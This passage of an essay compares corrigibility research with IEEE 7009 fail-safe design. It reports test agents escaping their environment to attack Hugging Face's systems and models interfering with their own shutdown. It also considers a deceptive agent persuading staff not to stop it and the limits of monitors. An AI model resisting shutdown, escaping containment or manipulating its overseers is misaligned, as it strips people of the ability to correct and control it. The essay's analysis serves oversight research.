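The conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason than the contrast between events and choices. Corrigibility includes not manipulating people and keeping any new systems correctable. Nothing in the public scope or index terms of IEEE 7009 suggests that a designer must demonstrate either. An agent could meet a requirement to stop within one second of a valid command and still lack both properties.

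Conversely, a corrigible system is not necessarily fail-safe. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI system should do if it receives a shutdown signal while controlling heavy machinery on a building site. If it immediately lets go of everything, it obeys the signal but may kill someone.

Corrigibility research and fail-safe design can support each other. *The Law of Stop* describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scoring system can make disobeying a stop command always unacceptable. If the penalty for disobeying is a million points, a task worth two million still justifies it. Benavoli and colleagues would instead rank the stop command above every other goal, so that no number of points could outweigh it. But this works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state", which is the purpose of fail-safe design.

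### Three objections

An engineer might reply that corrigibility is unnecessary if the stop is independent of the system. A relay that cuts the power works regardless of what the software does, and the nuclear inspection robot in the Safe-ROS study has a separate safety program for much the same reason.

A case from July 2026 partly supports this. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from and without the agents' help. But it could stop the agents only on its own systems, after they had done some damage, and OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

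*The Law of Stop* analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop would have been possible in principle, incidents involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. Better fail-safe design would help in these cases by providing an independent stop, even if it did nothing for corrigibility.

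Soares and colleagues would still not rely on an independent stop for a very capable system. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, because it may find a way to do so that they overlooked. Somebody also has to decide to use the stop, and a deceptive system can influence that decision without tampering with the stop itself. These concerns are remote for a delivery robot, where a relay is the better use of effort. They matter more for an agent that writes the reports its supervisors rely on. In either case, an independent stop makes resistance less effective but provides no evidence that the system would not resist.

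Another objection is that security engineers already design for intelligent opponents. They assume that an attacker will study the defences, so they don't treat break-ins as random events. A developer could combine IEEE 7009 with ordinary security practice and treat the AI system as a possible attacker.

This is sensible, and it answers much of the worry about multiplying probabilities. The nearest precedent is how organizations guard against dishonest employees. A bank gives its staff access to money, so it requires two people to approve a large transfer and keeps records that neither can alter. A hospital can similarly prevent an agent from changing its own permissions. But security plans depend on an estimate of what the attacker can do, and a bank knows much more about an employee's abilities than a developer knows about those of next year's model. The controls also limit what a system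 can do without changing what it would do if they failed.

The last objection is based on the phrase "anomalous behavior" in IEEE's description of P7009.1, the planned extension on interventions. If an agent's designers expect it to stop on command, a refusal is an anomaly. The extension could then cover resistance without mentioning corrigibility.

The wording is probably broad enough for that, but detection is difficult. A monitor can easily recognize an agent that keeps running ten seconds after a stop command. It will have much more trouble with an agent that persuades a nurse that stopping now would endanger patients, because the claim may be true, and an honest agent would give the same warning. To tell the two apart, someone has to check the claim against information the agent does not control. P7009.1 could usefully require that check, but it would show little about how the agent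 would behave in untested situations.

### Do today's models have the goals the theory assumes?

All of this theory describes agents with goals, and some critics doubt that today's models have goals stable enough for it to apply. A language model may write a poem in one conversation and debug a program in the next, and it will usually abandon either task when the user asks. On this view, a theorem about an agent with a fixed ranking of every outcome has little bearing on such a system.

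Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI agents pursue goals, but argues that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would make many of them harder to achieve. Thorstad also argues that models learn general lessons from their training. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered one before. Similarly, a model with enough experience of honouring shutdown requests should honour unfamiliar ones.

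*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of a well-known mathematical argument that agents with most possible goals would avoid shutdown. Developers don't pick goals at random, so how an agent would behave under most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

These criticisms weaken the claim that capable agents normally resist shutdown, but they don't rule resistance out, because even a temporary goal can lead to it. An agent that spends a week moving hospital records behaves as if it has that goal for a week, and it must make small sacrifices early on to finish later. That is roughly the patience that Thornley's third theorem requires. In tests, some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown, although clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the behaviour.

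Developers evidently take seriously the possibility that a model might resist shutdown. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including by resisting shutdown or retraining. A model may object openly, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, lists self-preservation and evading shutdown among the goals that a model must not pursue for their own sake.

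These statements cover much of what Soares and colleagues mean by corrigibility, and they are more specific than anything in the public record of IEEE 7009. But they describe what the companies want from their models, and training may not fully achieve it. Thornley's doubt about teaching an agent to leave its shutdown button alone applies too, since nobody can yet confirm that a model has learned the intended rule and will follow it in every situation.

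The companies' safety frameworks, which describe what the companies themselves will do, are weaker on this point. According to *The Law of Stop*, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not treat interruptibility as a design commitment or provide for halting a model that is already running. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and adding outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation.
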